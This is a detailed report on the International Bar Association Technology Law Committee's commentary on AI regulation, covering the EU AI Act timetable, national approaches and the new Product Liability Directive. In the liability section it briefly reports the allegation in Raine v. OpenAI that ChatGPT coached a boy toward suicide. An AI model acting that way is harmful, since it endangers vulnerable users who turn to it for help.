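# The International Bar Association's Technology Law Committee and its work on AI regulation

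## What the committee is and how it works on AI

The International Bar Association (IBA) is a worldwide association of lawyers and the organisations that represent them. Representatives of 34 national bar associations founded it in New York on 17 February 1947, and its head office is in London. Individual lawyers have been able to join since 1970, and by 2018 the IBA had more than 80,000 individual members and 190 member bar associations and law societies. Law firms can also be members. The IBA cannot make law or license or discipline lawyers, because those powers lie with legislatures, courts and national or regional bar authorities. It can publish rules and guidelines that lawyers are free to adopt, as some parties to international arbitrations do, and it can argue for changes in the law. *The Future Is Now* (IBA and Center for AI and Digital Policy, 2024) claims only that the association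 "influences the development of international law reform".

The IBA has committees for particular fields of law, and the Technology Law Committee is the one for lawyers who work on technology. In November 2026, the IBA's *Technology Law Committee* page described its mandate as covering "a wide range of tech-related areas". The current co-chairs are Gustavo Giay and Roland Mathys. The committee has eight subcommittees: AI and robotics, cybersecurity, fintech, data law, technology disputes, life sciences, online platforms (together with e-commerce and social media), and outsourcing and managed services. A dispute over an AI credit-scoring model or diagnostic tool could as easily belong to the fintech, data law or life sciences subcommittee as to the one for AI.

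Most of the committee's output on AI consists of short articles, conference sessions and webinars. Members volunteer to write the articles. In the February 2022 issue of the IBA's e-bulletin, which carried the latest batch, then co-chair Sajai Singh encouraged members to "send in some scholarly works". The committee's officers plan the conference sessions and webinars, and panellists speak at them. The committee also makes podcasts, often with a guest from outside the committee. In one, the privacy barrister Melissa Stock interviews Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, about police use of facial recognition. The committee occasionally publishes a longer guide, such as one on the regulation of the metaverse.

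The IBA itself takes no position in any of these formats. Article authors and panellists speak for themselves. The IBA's *Guidelines and Regulations to Provide Insights on Public Policies* (2024), a collective report on AI by law firms in several jurisdictions, carries a disclaimer that the findings are the work of the participating firms and "do not necessarily reflect the views" of the IBA. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a short article signed by one lawyer, since the report was a full-length work published under the association's name. Institutional positions have to come from the IBA's leadership or from bodies it sets up for the purpose, such as the IBA AI Institute, launched on 8 June 2026.

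### Authors with clients

One objection to the articles is that most of their authors are lawyers in private practice, with firms to promote and clients to keep. The heading of an IBA article typically gives the author's name, firm, city and e-mail address, which also advertises the author to anyone who needs a lawyer in that country. The clients of such firms are more likely to be companies that build or buy AI than people refused a loan by an AI system. Some of the writing reflects these commercial interests. For example, on the IBA's web page *Publications for Technology Law Committee*, the summary of a piece on AI in India offers advice on "turning the regulatory obligations into competitive advantages".

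These lawyers know how the rules work in practice. They advise clients who have to redesign a consent form before a deadline, or who want to know whether an employer may still check a job applicant's background under India's new data protection law. The committee has published articles on both questions, which the text of a statute seldom settles. The lawyers' experience is a good reason to trust the articles on what a rule requires and where compliance is difficult, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether the rule is too strict, because their clients have a stake in that answer.

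Two IBA articles on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law illustrate the difference. In *The EU's draft regulation on artificial intelligence (part 1)*, Yordanova (2021), a researcher at the university KU Leuven, called the draft "a very bad example for legislative technique". In *EU Draft Regulation for Regulating AI*, Escribano (2021), of Ernst & Young's law practice in Madrid, described the draft without attacking it and advised organisations to start classifying their AI systems early. Two articles are weak evidence, but the contrast fits the objection. Yordanova's article also shows that the committee does publish academics.

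### The record in numbers

In May 2026 the IBA's publications page for the committee listed thirty articles, dated from 28 May 2024 to 10 March 2026. Thirty is probably the page's limit. An older copy of the list also has thirty, dated from 9 January 2024 to 30 April 2025, and 23 articles appear on both. The November 2026 version of the IBA's committee page adds two more, one on digital regulation in Mexico and one on accessible communications services in Ukraine, bringing the total to 39 articles between January 2024 and June 2026. The true figure may be a little higher, since the Mexican article is dated 10 March 2026 but was missing from the May list.

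Five of the 39 centre on AI:

| Country | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | The government's approach to AI regulation | 10 March 2026 |
| India | AI strategies under the new data protection law | 10 March 2026 |
| Colombia | AI governance inside organisations | 29 April 2025 |
| Australia | AI regulation in a global setting | 18 August 2024 |
| Brazil | Automated decision-making | 9 June 2024 |

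A few others touch on AI, including the Mexican article and one on Jordan's cybercrime and privacy laws. None of the 39 is devoted to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. That is odd, because the Act was published and its first duties took effect during the period, and other EU technology laws got their own articles: the Digital Services Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Product Liability Directive.

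The list most likely reflects who volunteered. Ten of the 39 articles are about Pakistan, twice as many as are about AI, and they range from 5G and electric vehicles to space policy. An editor planning coverage of world technology law would be unlikely to choose that mix. Nineteen of the articles also came out on just three days, two of them in April 2025 and one in March 2026. The IBA's work on AI is also spread across the association. Its *Artificial intelligence and technology* page links to committee articles from spring 2026 on AI in mental health services and on authenticating evidence, neither of which is on the Technology Law Committee's list. The March 2023 webinar on ChatGPT listed in the IBA's *Intellectual Property, Communications and Technology content* came from the Corporate Counsel Forum, a separate IBA group for in-house lawyers.

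The committee also wrote about the AI Act while it was still a proposal. Yordanova's first article appeared on 25 June 2021, two months after the Commission published its draft. Her second, on high-risk systems, appeared in the IBA's February 2022 e-bulletin alongside a piece by Asma Idder and Stephane Coulaux on AI in criminal justice. Escribano's article is dated 2 August 2021, but the IBA published it without naming a committee.

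### The law behind the articles

Some legal terms recur in this material. Soft law is guidance, codes and principles that are not binding as a statute is, though a regulator or court may take them into account. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it caused even if it was not careless, so the injured person has to prove the harm and its cause but not fault. Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Its main text in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

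The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. The third covers systems with only transparency duties. According to a scholarly commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, these duties apply to chatbots, which could pass for a person, and to synthetic images, sound and text, which must be marked as artificially generated. The fourth level covers all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

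An AI system can be high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I of the Act, and the rules apply from different dates for each. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets credit. Annex I lists existing product safety laws. An AI system falls under Annex I if it is a product regulated by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Software in a surgical robot is the standard example. General-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, have a separate chapter that was not in the 2021 proposal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains in its October 2026 update that the duties in this chapter depend on what a model can do.

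The Act also divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses one in professional work. (The 2021 draft, and therefore the articles about it, called the deployer a "user".) For a high-risk system most of the labour falls on the provider:

- managing the system's risks over its whole life and checking the data used to train and test it;
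- writing technical documentation and building in automatic records of what the system does;
- designing it so that people can oversee it, and making it accurate, robust and secure;
- passing a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements, and then monitoring it once it is in use.

The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and watch how the system performs.

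The newest ban shows how the division works. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant to generate such material, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material. A design studio that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator for ordinary work therefore does not break the ban, though the company that sold the generator may.

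### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the Act's calendar. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the Annex III uses were due to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
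| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; duties on AI literacy (staff knowledge of AI) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins for all rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; the marking duty for generators already on the market before August 2026 |
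| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

In December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the high-risk duties, which make up most of the Act, are not. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for Annex III and by a year for Annex I.

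The main reason is a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a specification the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without standards, it has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" requires. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but according to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that will supervise the rules.

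Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only bought itself time. She is largely right about the core of the high-risk regime, where the list of duties is almost unchanged, but some of the other changes are substantive. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support it. Machinery leaves the Act's main regime, and equivalent requirements are to follow under the EU's machinery law by August 2028. A provider that has put a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

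The Omnibus leaves data protection law in place alongside the Act, so a bank that scores borrowers with AI must also comply with the GDPR. But it widens one exception, so that providers and deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a system. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.

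All 39 articles listed by the committee predate these amendments. The newest is dated 22 June 2026, a month before the EU's Official Journal published the Omnibus, so any date the articles give for the high-risk duties comes from the old timetable.

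## Commentary on the EU AI Act and national AI rules

The lawyers who have written for the committee about Ukraine, Mexico and Australia all compare their country's rules with the EU AI Act, which they treat as a model that a government can copy, adapt or do without. They agree that AI needs rules, but differ over how soon a country needs a new law and how much existing law can do in the meantime.

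### Ukraine's two stages

In a White Paper of June 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation chose a "bottom-up" path to AI regulation, with two to three years of soft law followed by a statute similar to the AI Act. Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), lawyers at the firm AVELLUM in Kyiv, describe this plan in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, where they examine how a country that wants to join the EU should align itself with a demanding law that is still changing.

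The ministry wanted to protect human rights without holding back Ukrainian companies, and it feared that strict rules imposed too early would do the second. On its web page *Regulation*, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation gives a further reason, which is that the future regulator also needs time to build up its capacity. In the first stage, companies can use six instruments:

| Instrument | What a company does |
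|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Tests AI or blockchain products under state supervision, with advice on safety, legal compliance and intellectual property |
| Code of conduct (December 2024) | Commits to shared ethical principles, sets up risk management and reports on its own compliance |
| Sector recommendations | Follows guidance written for its field, such as media, education or legal work |
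| Impact assessment | Rates its system as a low, medium or high risk to human rights, with a method based on the Council of Europe's HUDERIA framework |
| Labelling | Tells consumers about the system's architecture, training data and decision-making algorithms |
| Legal aid platform | Gets advice on future requirements if it is not in the sandbox |

All of this is voluntary, though existing laws on personal data and intellectual property still apply. The second stage would introduce compulsory duties that increase with a system's risk, a transitional period, and an authority able to impose sanctions. The framework does not cover the defence sector.

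The article explains the plan clearly but reports few results. When it was published, some of the instruments already existed, including the code and the sector recommendations, while others, such as the legal aid platform, were still proposals in the White Paper. Kozhukhar and Petrenko do not report how many companies have entered the sandbox or what happens to a signatory that ignores the code. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, fourteen companies, including Grammarly and MacPaw, have formed an organisation for the ethical use of AI, a modest number given that this stage is meant to prepare a whole industry.

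Kozhukhar and Petrenko also cite "some uncertainty around the AI Act itself" as a reason for the gradual approach. Their footnote cites the wrong law, the European Commission's "Omnibus I" package of February 2025, which concerns sustainability rules and EU investments. The proposal to amend the AI Act came on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The ministry published its White Paper seventeen months before that proposal, so doubts about the amendments could be a reason to keep the gradual approach but cannot explain why the ministry originally chose it.

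They have held up fairly well as such a reason. If Ukraine had copied the Act's original dates in 2024, its companies would have faced high-risk duties from August 2026, more than a year before companies in the EU. But the duties themselves barely changed, so Ukrainian companies still have much the same law to prepare for.

Ukraine has since moved towards legislation. In March 2026, the month the article appeared, the European Commission set out its conditions for Ukraine's accession, which include aligning Ukrainian law with European standards on AI. A national programme adopted in April calls for a separate AI statute. The legal newspaper SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reports both steps, along with the first meeting in June of a working group of more than 100 people, including members of parliament, officials and outside experts.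 The ministry announced the same month that the country was moving on from self-regulation, according to SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). The law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine* gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the planned date for submitting a bill. Kozhukhar and Petrenko had treated the pace as the ministry's own choice, but it now depends partly on the accession process.

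The ministry still issues soft law. Its April 2026 guidance, listed by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises organisations to assess AI systems by how autonomous they are, from tools that help draft text to agents that act across several systems.

Some Ukrainians object to the European model itself. A specialist cited in Статус's *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* ("European AI laws do not suit Ukraine", 2026) argues that the EU wrote its rules for peaceful uses and took no account of war. The defence exemption addresses much of this objection. Kozhukhar and Petrenko report the reasoning behind it, which is that limits on military AI would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against the aggressor, so only international humanitarian law should apply. The exemption does not cover civilian systems affected by the war, such as software that decides who qualifies for public benefits,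 which a law modelled on the Act would class as high-risk.

### Colombia and Mexico

Colombia and Mexico do not have to align with EU law, but European ideas have reached both. The committee's article on Colombia, *Navigating the artificial intelligence landscape*, dated 29 April 2025, is about how an organisation should govern its own use of AI. The IBA's summary lists data protection, intellectual property, compliance and ethics as the main considerations, and then discusses two Colombian documents.

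The first is Circular 002 of 2024 from the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which supervises data protection. Under it, organisations should check that processing personal data with AI is necessary and proportionate, and carry out a privacy impact study. According to JD Supra, a site for law firm publications, the safeguards must be in place before an organisation collects the data. The second is the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), also known as CONPES 4144, in which CONPES, the national council for economic and social policy, set out its plans for AI. The policy runs to 2030, and Digital Watch's *Colombia's national AI policy* lists research, infrastructure, governance, talent and access to data as the areas where the country has to catch up.

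Neither document is a statute, which weakens any compliance programme built on them. The law firm Dentons, in *New External Circular No. 002 issued by the SIC* (2024), notes that circulars do not have the status of law and that the Superintendence regards them as interpretative guidelines. A company would still be unwise to ignore Circular No. 002, because it shows how the Superintendence interprets the binding data protection law. CONPES 4144 has less bearing on a company's daily decisions, since it is mainly a programme for the government.

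The article also appeared just before the Colombian government introduced a general AI bill on 28 July 2025. Ius Laboris' *Unpacking Colombia's new AI Bill* (2025) describes the bill as drawing on European and Latin American frameworks. Morrison Foerster lists two more bills from 29 July 2026, one general and one on AI and employment. Supervision is still split among several bodies, and the law firm CMS considers AI-specific enforcement "not yet consolidated".

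In the committee's article of 10 March 2026, *Regulatory challenges in Mexico posed by technology and the digital economy*, Olea, Frías and Ramirez (2026) treat AI as one part of a wider problem of consumer protection and competition. All three work in the Mexico City office of Greenberg Traurig. They contrast the EU, which imposes duties before harm occurs, with the United States, where agencies bring cases afterwards. Mexico has no dedicated AI law, and the many proposals of 2024 and 2025 mostly set out principles without technical detail.

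They favour more prevention. They want Mexico to consider advance duties for specific companies in digital markets, and to address dark patterns (designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make) and algorithm-driven personalised advertising. On AI, they ask for a clear classification of risks, coordination between regulators and a national strategy to stop the states from taking different approaches. Treating AI this way has an advantage, because a misleading interface harms consumers whether or not AI designed it.

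The article's main weakness is that Olea and colleagues describe the EU and US approaches as different in kind and recommend drawing on best practice from both, but do not say which should prevail when they conflict. They discuss no particular Mexican bill. Mexico has also folded its autonomous data protection, competition and telecommunications agencies into new bodies, and they suggest this could improve coordination. They do not consider whether the new bodies will be as independent of the government as the old ones, though a preventive regime would give the new bodies more power.

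Olea and colleagues also mention the EU's Digital Omnibus, as a sign of a turn to simpler rules. Their footnote cites the proposal that amends the GDPR and other data laws, not the separate one for the AI Act. The committee published two articles on the same day that mentioned EU simplification, but neither cited the proposal that was about to change the AI Act's timetable.

Three months later, the IBA's news service reported arguments against copying the EU's approach. In *Artificial intelligence*, Deslandes (2026) interviewed officers of the IBA's Latin American Regional Forum. Jose Luis Ambrosy, a partner in a Santiago law firm, said the region was following the EU's risk-based approach. Andrea Saffie, also a partner in Santiago, warned that the cost of documentation, testing and incident reporting duties can strain small companies and regulators with little money, and push innovation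 into the informal economy. She also pointed out that the EU built its Act on laws it had already harmonised, while Latin American countries differ in their data, consumer and competition law.

Ukraine's soft-law stage is one possible reply to Saffie's first objection, about resources, because it gives the regulator time to prepare. Chile's bill contains another, with sandboxes and special measures for small companies. Her second objection, that each country would have to fit the European text to its own statutes, is harder to answer because a delay does not reduce that work.

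### Australia and the reach of existing law

A country can also regulate AI with the laws it already has. The committee's example is Australia. In *AI regulations*, dated 18 August 2024, Klaric (2024), a lawyer at Stephens Lawyers & Consultants in Melbourne, asks whether existing laws are enough. She lists the Australian laws that already apply to AI, including those on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination, copyright and online safety. Since 2021, the rules on medical devices have also covered some medical software.

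Most of her evidence comes from Robodebt, a government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the income a person had declared with what employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not reply with details, the software averaged the reported income over the period and calculated a debt. Someone might earn AU$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging gives AU$1,000 for every fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. The law required the department to use the actual income in each fortnight, and its own lawyers had told it so in 2014.

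In 2020 the government agreed to pay AU$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people and to return what it had collected from them. Klaric puts the settlement that a federal judge approved in June 2021 at AU$1.8 billion. A Royal Commission made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions, plain-language notices that a decision is automated, publishing the rules and algorithms so that experts can examine them, and a body to audit automated decision systems.

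Robodebt is an odd choice for an article on AI because the software applied a fixed arithmetic rule and was not trained on data, but it is a good test of existing law. Australian law already prohibited what the software did, which helped the victims in court, but the scheme still ran for five years. The case supports Klaric's conclusion that rules need quick and cheap enforcement better than it supports any conclusion about AI itself.

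The article was also out of date when the IBA published it in August. An earlier version, Klaric (2024), had appeared on her firm's website in April. The August text mentions the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act on 13 March but not the Act's entry into force on 1 August. The Australian government later published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and a voluntary safety standard, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge reported. But *Navigating AI Regulation in Australia and Beyond*, a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke, still describes Australia as having no AI-specific laws and applying technology-neutral ones.

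### Buadoo's constants

Michael Buadoo, of Buadoo & Co in Washington DC, turns this reliance on older law into a general theory. Buadoo (2026), in *Technology and the law*, published by the committee on 10 March 2026, never mentions AI, but his proposal would apply to it. He argues in four steps:

1. Technology is a means by which people and institutions act. Algorithms "do not assume legal responsibility", so a law aimed at the technology itself obscures who is accountable.
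2. Technology changes faster than legislatures work. A law written for a particular tool soon becomes obsolete, and business loses the predictability it needs.
3. Some things persist through every change. The IBA's summary of the article names five: data flows, system architecture, accountability mechanisms, intermediaries and institutional responsibility.
4. Commercial law already has doctrines for these. Agency law settles when one party answers for another's acts, for instance, and the law on breach and force majeure separates unforeseeable failures from careless ones.

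Law should therefore focus on what stays constant. Whoever controls a system should answer for it, even if they call themselves a neutral platform. Buadoo's best example is trade documents. Under the United Nations model laws on electronic commerce, the test is whether an electronic record does the same legal job as a paper one, which works for any file format.

His examples of failure are less convincing. He criticises the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for listing specific acts, such as unauthorised access, which fit cloud systems poorly. He also criticises the GDPR because regulators have spent their effort on consent screens and cookies. But the GDPR is broadly technology-neutral and governs the handling of personal data, which is close to the first of his constants. If its enforcement still focused on superficial matters, then basing a law on something durable does not guarantee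 good regulation. A second difficulty is that commercial law mainly serves parties who deal with each other, and someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system usually has no contract with the company that built the system.

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose, which is close to Buadoo's advice to regulate "the underlying activity rather than the enabling mechanisms". This approach was harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, which have no single purpose. The same model can write advertisements, sort job applications and produce computer code. Legislators had to add a chapter about the technology itself. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, including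 testing for serious risks.

Part of that chapter supports Buadoo. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is the kind of technical detail he expects to become outdated, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing. The legislators seem to have expected this too, since they let the Commission change the threshold.

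The rest of the chapter shows what his theory leaves out. His principle that responsibility follows control explains why a model's developer should document it, since only the developer knows how it was trained. But the principle doesn't help decide which dangers to test for or how much testing is enough. It is also awkward to apply to models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers no longer control how people use them, so on Buadoo's principle much of the responsibility would pass to the users. The Act relaxes some duties for open models but keeps the full set for the most capable ones. The constants help a legislator decide who should be responsible, but the legislator would still need rules about the technology to decide what those people are responsible for.

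### Conference sessions, webinars and a podcast

The committee's events cover the same topics as its articles but are much less well documented. The Communications Law Committee led the session *AI regulations: a rising global issue* in Paris on 31 October 2023, with the Technology Law Committee as one of two partners. The programme, the International Bar Association's *AI regulations* (2023), lists speakers from Google DeepMind, the Bank of Ghana and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, and two lawyers in private practice. One of the lawyers, Klaric, based her Australian article on her talk, but much of the article concerns events of 2024, so it is not a transcript. The programme is the only surviving record of the other four speakers' contributions.

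On 7 and 8 November 2024 the Technology Law Committee led round tables on AI in Budapest. The programme, the International Bar Association's *The AI battlefields* (2024), lists eleven topics and 32 moderators. The topics included data protection in large language models, liability, company policies on AI, and copyright in training material. Only one title, on the financial sector, mentioned European AI regulation. Moderators were to introduce each topic, after which "the participants do the rest". This format suits frank discussion but produces no papers, and the programme is the only surviving record.

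The International Bar Association (IBA) published its podcast *Navigating AI regulation* on 13 January 2025 with a short description and no transcript. Marc Rotenberg, who chairs the IBA's AI Task Force, discusses the AI Act with Susie Alegre, a human rights barrister, and Ed Turtle, a product lawyer at the firm Cooley. The description also covers product liability and the Council of Europe's framework on AI. It mentions no disagreement between the three, who work in different fields. In separate films listed on the IBA's AI page, Alegre talks about privacy, impact assessments and the environmental effects of AI infrastructure, and Rotenberg talks about the AI Act and the need to regulate. Turtle works on product safety and liability, where the main concern is what a manufacturer owes to the people its product may harm.

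The committee led its own session in Toronto on 6 November 2025, chaired by Gustavo Giay. According to the programme, the International Bar Association's *AI regulation unveiled* (2025), the session was to survey national and international rules and advise businesses on compliance. The speakers came from law firms in Brazil, Germany, Canada and China. Unlike in Paris, none came from a regulator or an AI company. The programme is the only surviving account of the session. Any advice on the AI Act's deadlines would soon have needed revisiting, because the Commission proposed changing them thirteen days later.

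The IBA scheduled a webinar on preparing for the Act for 4 November 2026, after the change. The International Bar Association's announcement, *Readiness for the EU AI Act across Europe* (2026), lists the IBA European Regional Forum and the Technology Law Committee as organisers, and an informatics specialist from the Ionian University in Corfu and lawyers from Athens and Barcelona as speakers. Registration is free for up to 1,000 people. The webinar is to include practical cases from people who have already helped clients prepare, but the announcement does not describe these cases, which would be the committee's most direct evidence of how companies are coping with the Act.

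## Commentary on liability and data protection

The AI Act gives people no general right to compensation when an AI system harms them. They must claim it under liability law or, if the harm came from the use of their personal data, data protection law. The committee has published articles on both.

The committee's main article on liability is *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* (Kiefer and Herlitz, 2025). The directive replaces one from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. Kiefer and Herlitz expect "a massive increase in liability". Both work at the German law firm reuschlaw, and their advice is for companies that make software.

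No court has tested that prediction yet. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies only to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December outside both directives until a correction in May 2026. Kiefer and Herlitz give the deadline for member states to change their national laws, 9 December 2026, but not the cut-off for products, which matters to companies with software already on sale.

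### Software under the Product Liability Directive

Lawyers agreed that the 1985 directive covered software built into a device, but disagreed about whether it covered software sold on its own. The new directive lists software as a product. In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the articles, the European Union adds that this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud.

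Kiefer and Herlitz write that this leaves "no room for dispute", but the directive does not cover services as such, and many AI products look like services. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a test based on whether the provider gives people software to use as a tool or uses software to deliver a service. A companion chatbot would clearly be a product under this test. The proposal is tentative because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

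Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. They usually lose the exemption if they charge for it or take users' personal data in return.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Kiefer and Herlitz leave out the point about learning, although it is the most important one for AI.

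The paper also overstates manufacturers' duty to update software. It says they "have an obligation" to keep their software safe through updates for as long as they are able to, but the directive's recitals state that it "does not impose any obligation to provide updates". A manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous flaw has to pay if the flaw hurts someone, but nobody can sue it under the directive merely for failing to send the fix. A duty to send it has to come from another law, such as the Cyber Resilience Act.

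The manufacturer is the main party liable, and for an AI system this includes its provider. The maker of a defective component, such as a separate company that developed the AI model, is also liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the injured person can sue the company that stores and ships the product. Distributors and some online platforms are liable only if they fail to name a responsible company within a month.

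Kiefer and Herlitz describe a shorter chain, from manufacturer to importer to online shop. They also write that a larger manufacturer can become "solely liable" by agreeing not to reclaim its costs from a small software supplier. Such an agreement only determines which company bears the cost, and the injured person can still sue either.

The directive compensates individuals for three kinds of damage:

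- death or injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work;
- the loss or corruption of data not used for work.

Kiefer and Herlitz do not mention psychological harm, which is one of the more likely injuries from a chatbot. The European Law Institute expects European courts to hear cases like *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him. Compensation under the directive has no upper limit, so Germany must abolish its €85 million cap. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

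### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is hard for someone who cannot see how the software works, so the directive helps in two ways. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. In some situations the court must also presume part of the case, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

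| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The defect | The defendant fails to disclose the evidence |
| The defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| The defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect |
| The defect, the link or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

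The rule in the last row was written with AI in mind. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. Kiefer and Herlitz expect courts to apply "the presumption rule" in most software cases. They may be right, but the claimant still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. National courts will also decide what counts as "excessively" difficult.

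Michot and Kristensen (2026) point out in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, a memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, that a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements can also lead a court to presume a defect. This will help claimants little until the Act's postponed high-risk duties apply.

Kiefer and Herlitz advise companies to keep evidence that could clear them, but hardly describe the defences. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect resulted from following the law, or that even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed it. Member states may exclude the second defence. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within its control. The manufacturer's liability can be reduced if the injured person was careless, for instance by ignoring an update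 that would have prevented the accident, but not because a hacker was involved.

A claimant has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Even within that period, her right to sue ends ten years after the product reached the market. Kiefer and Herlitz write that this limit is 25 years for "latent defects", but the directive allows 25 years only for injuries that are slow to appear. An owner whose house is flooded after eleven years because of a hidden defect therefore has no claim.

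### A worked example

Suppose a woman buys an AI-controlled water heater in March 2027, made by a Korean company and imported by a Dutch one. A year later the manufacturer sends an update that changes how the heater learns the household's habits. The next morning the heater sends near-boiling water to the shower and burns her arm.

The heater and its software are both products. The heater is defective because people are entitled to expect a shower that does not scald them. She can sue the manufacturer, the importer or both, and if another company developed the faulty software, she can sue that company too. The directive covers her burn, medical bills and lost wages, and her pain if national law compensates for it.

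Proof should be fairly easy. Scalding water is an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes the defect, and burns are a typical result, so it presumes that the defect caused them. If the manufacturer replies that she had overridden the temperature limit, it would have to prove this, probably from the heater's records, which the court can order it to disclose. It cannot argue that the heater was safe when she bought it, because the defect came from its own update.

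Now suppose that volunteers wrote the new software and gave it away. If the manufacturer included it in the update, little changes for her. She cannot sue the volunteers, but the manufacturer is responsible for everything it builds in. If she found the software online and installed it without the manufacturer's consent, she is in a much weaker position. The manufacturer does not control outside software merely because the heater can run it. Nobody is liable to her under the directive unless she can show that the heater itself was unsafe, perhaps because it had no separate temperature limit.

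Or suppose the update burns nobody but makes the heater run all night, and her electricity bill triples. She has no claim under the directive, because her loss is purely financial. The heater may not even be defective, since a defect is a lack of safety and a wasteful heater can be safe. She would have to rely on her contract with the seller or on other national law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

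The European Commission had proposed a second directive, on claims that depend on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page traces the proposal's history from September 2022. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. A study for the Parliament in September 2024 recommended going further, with a regulation on liability for all software. The Commission instead announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. The Parliament's internal market committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in May 2025, and the Commission formally withdrew it that October.

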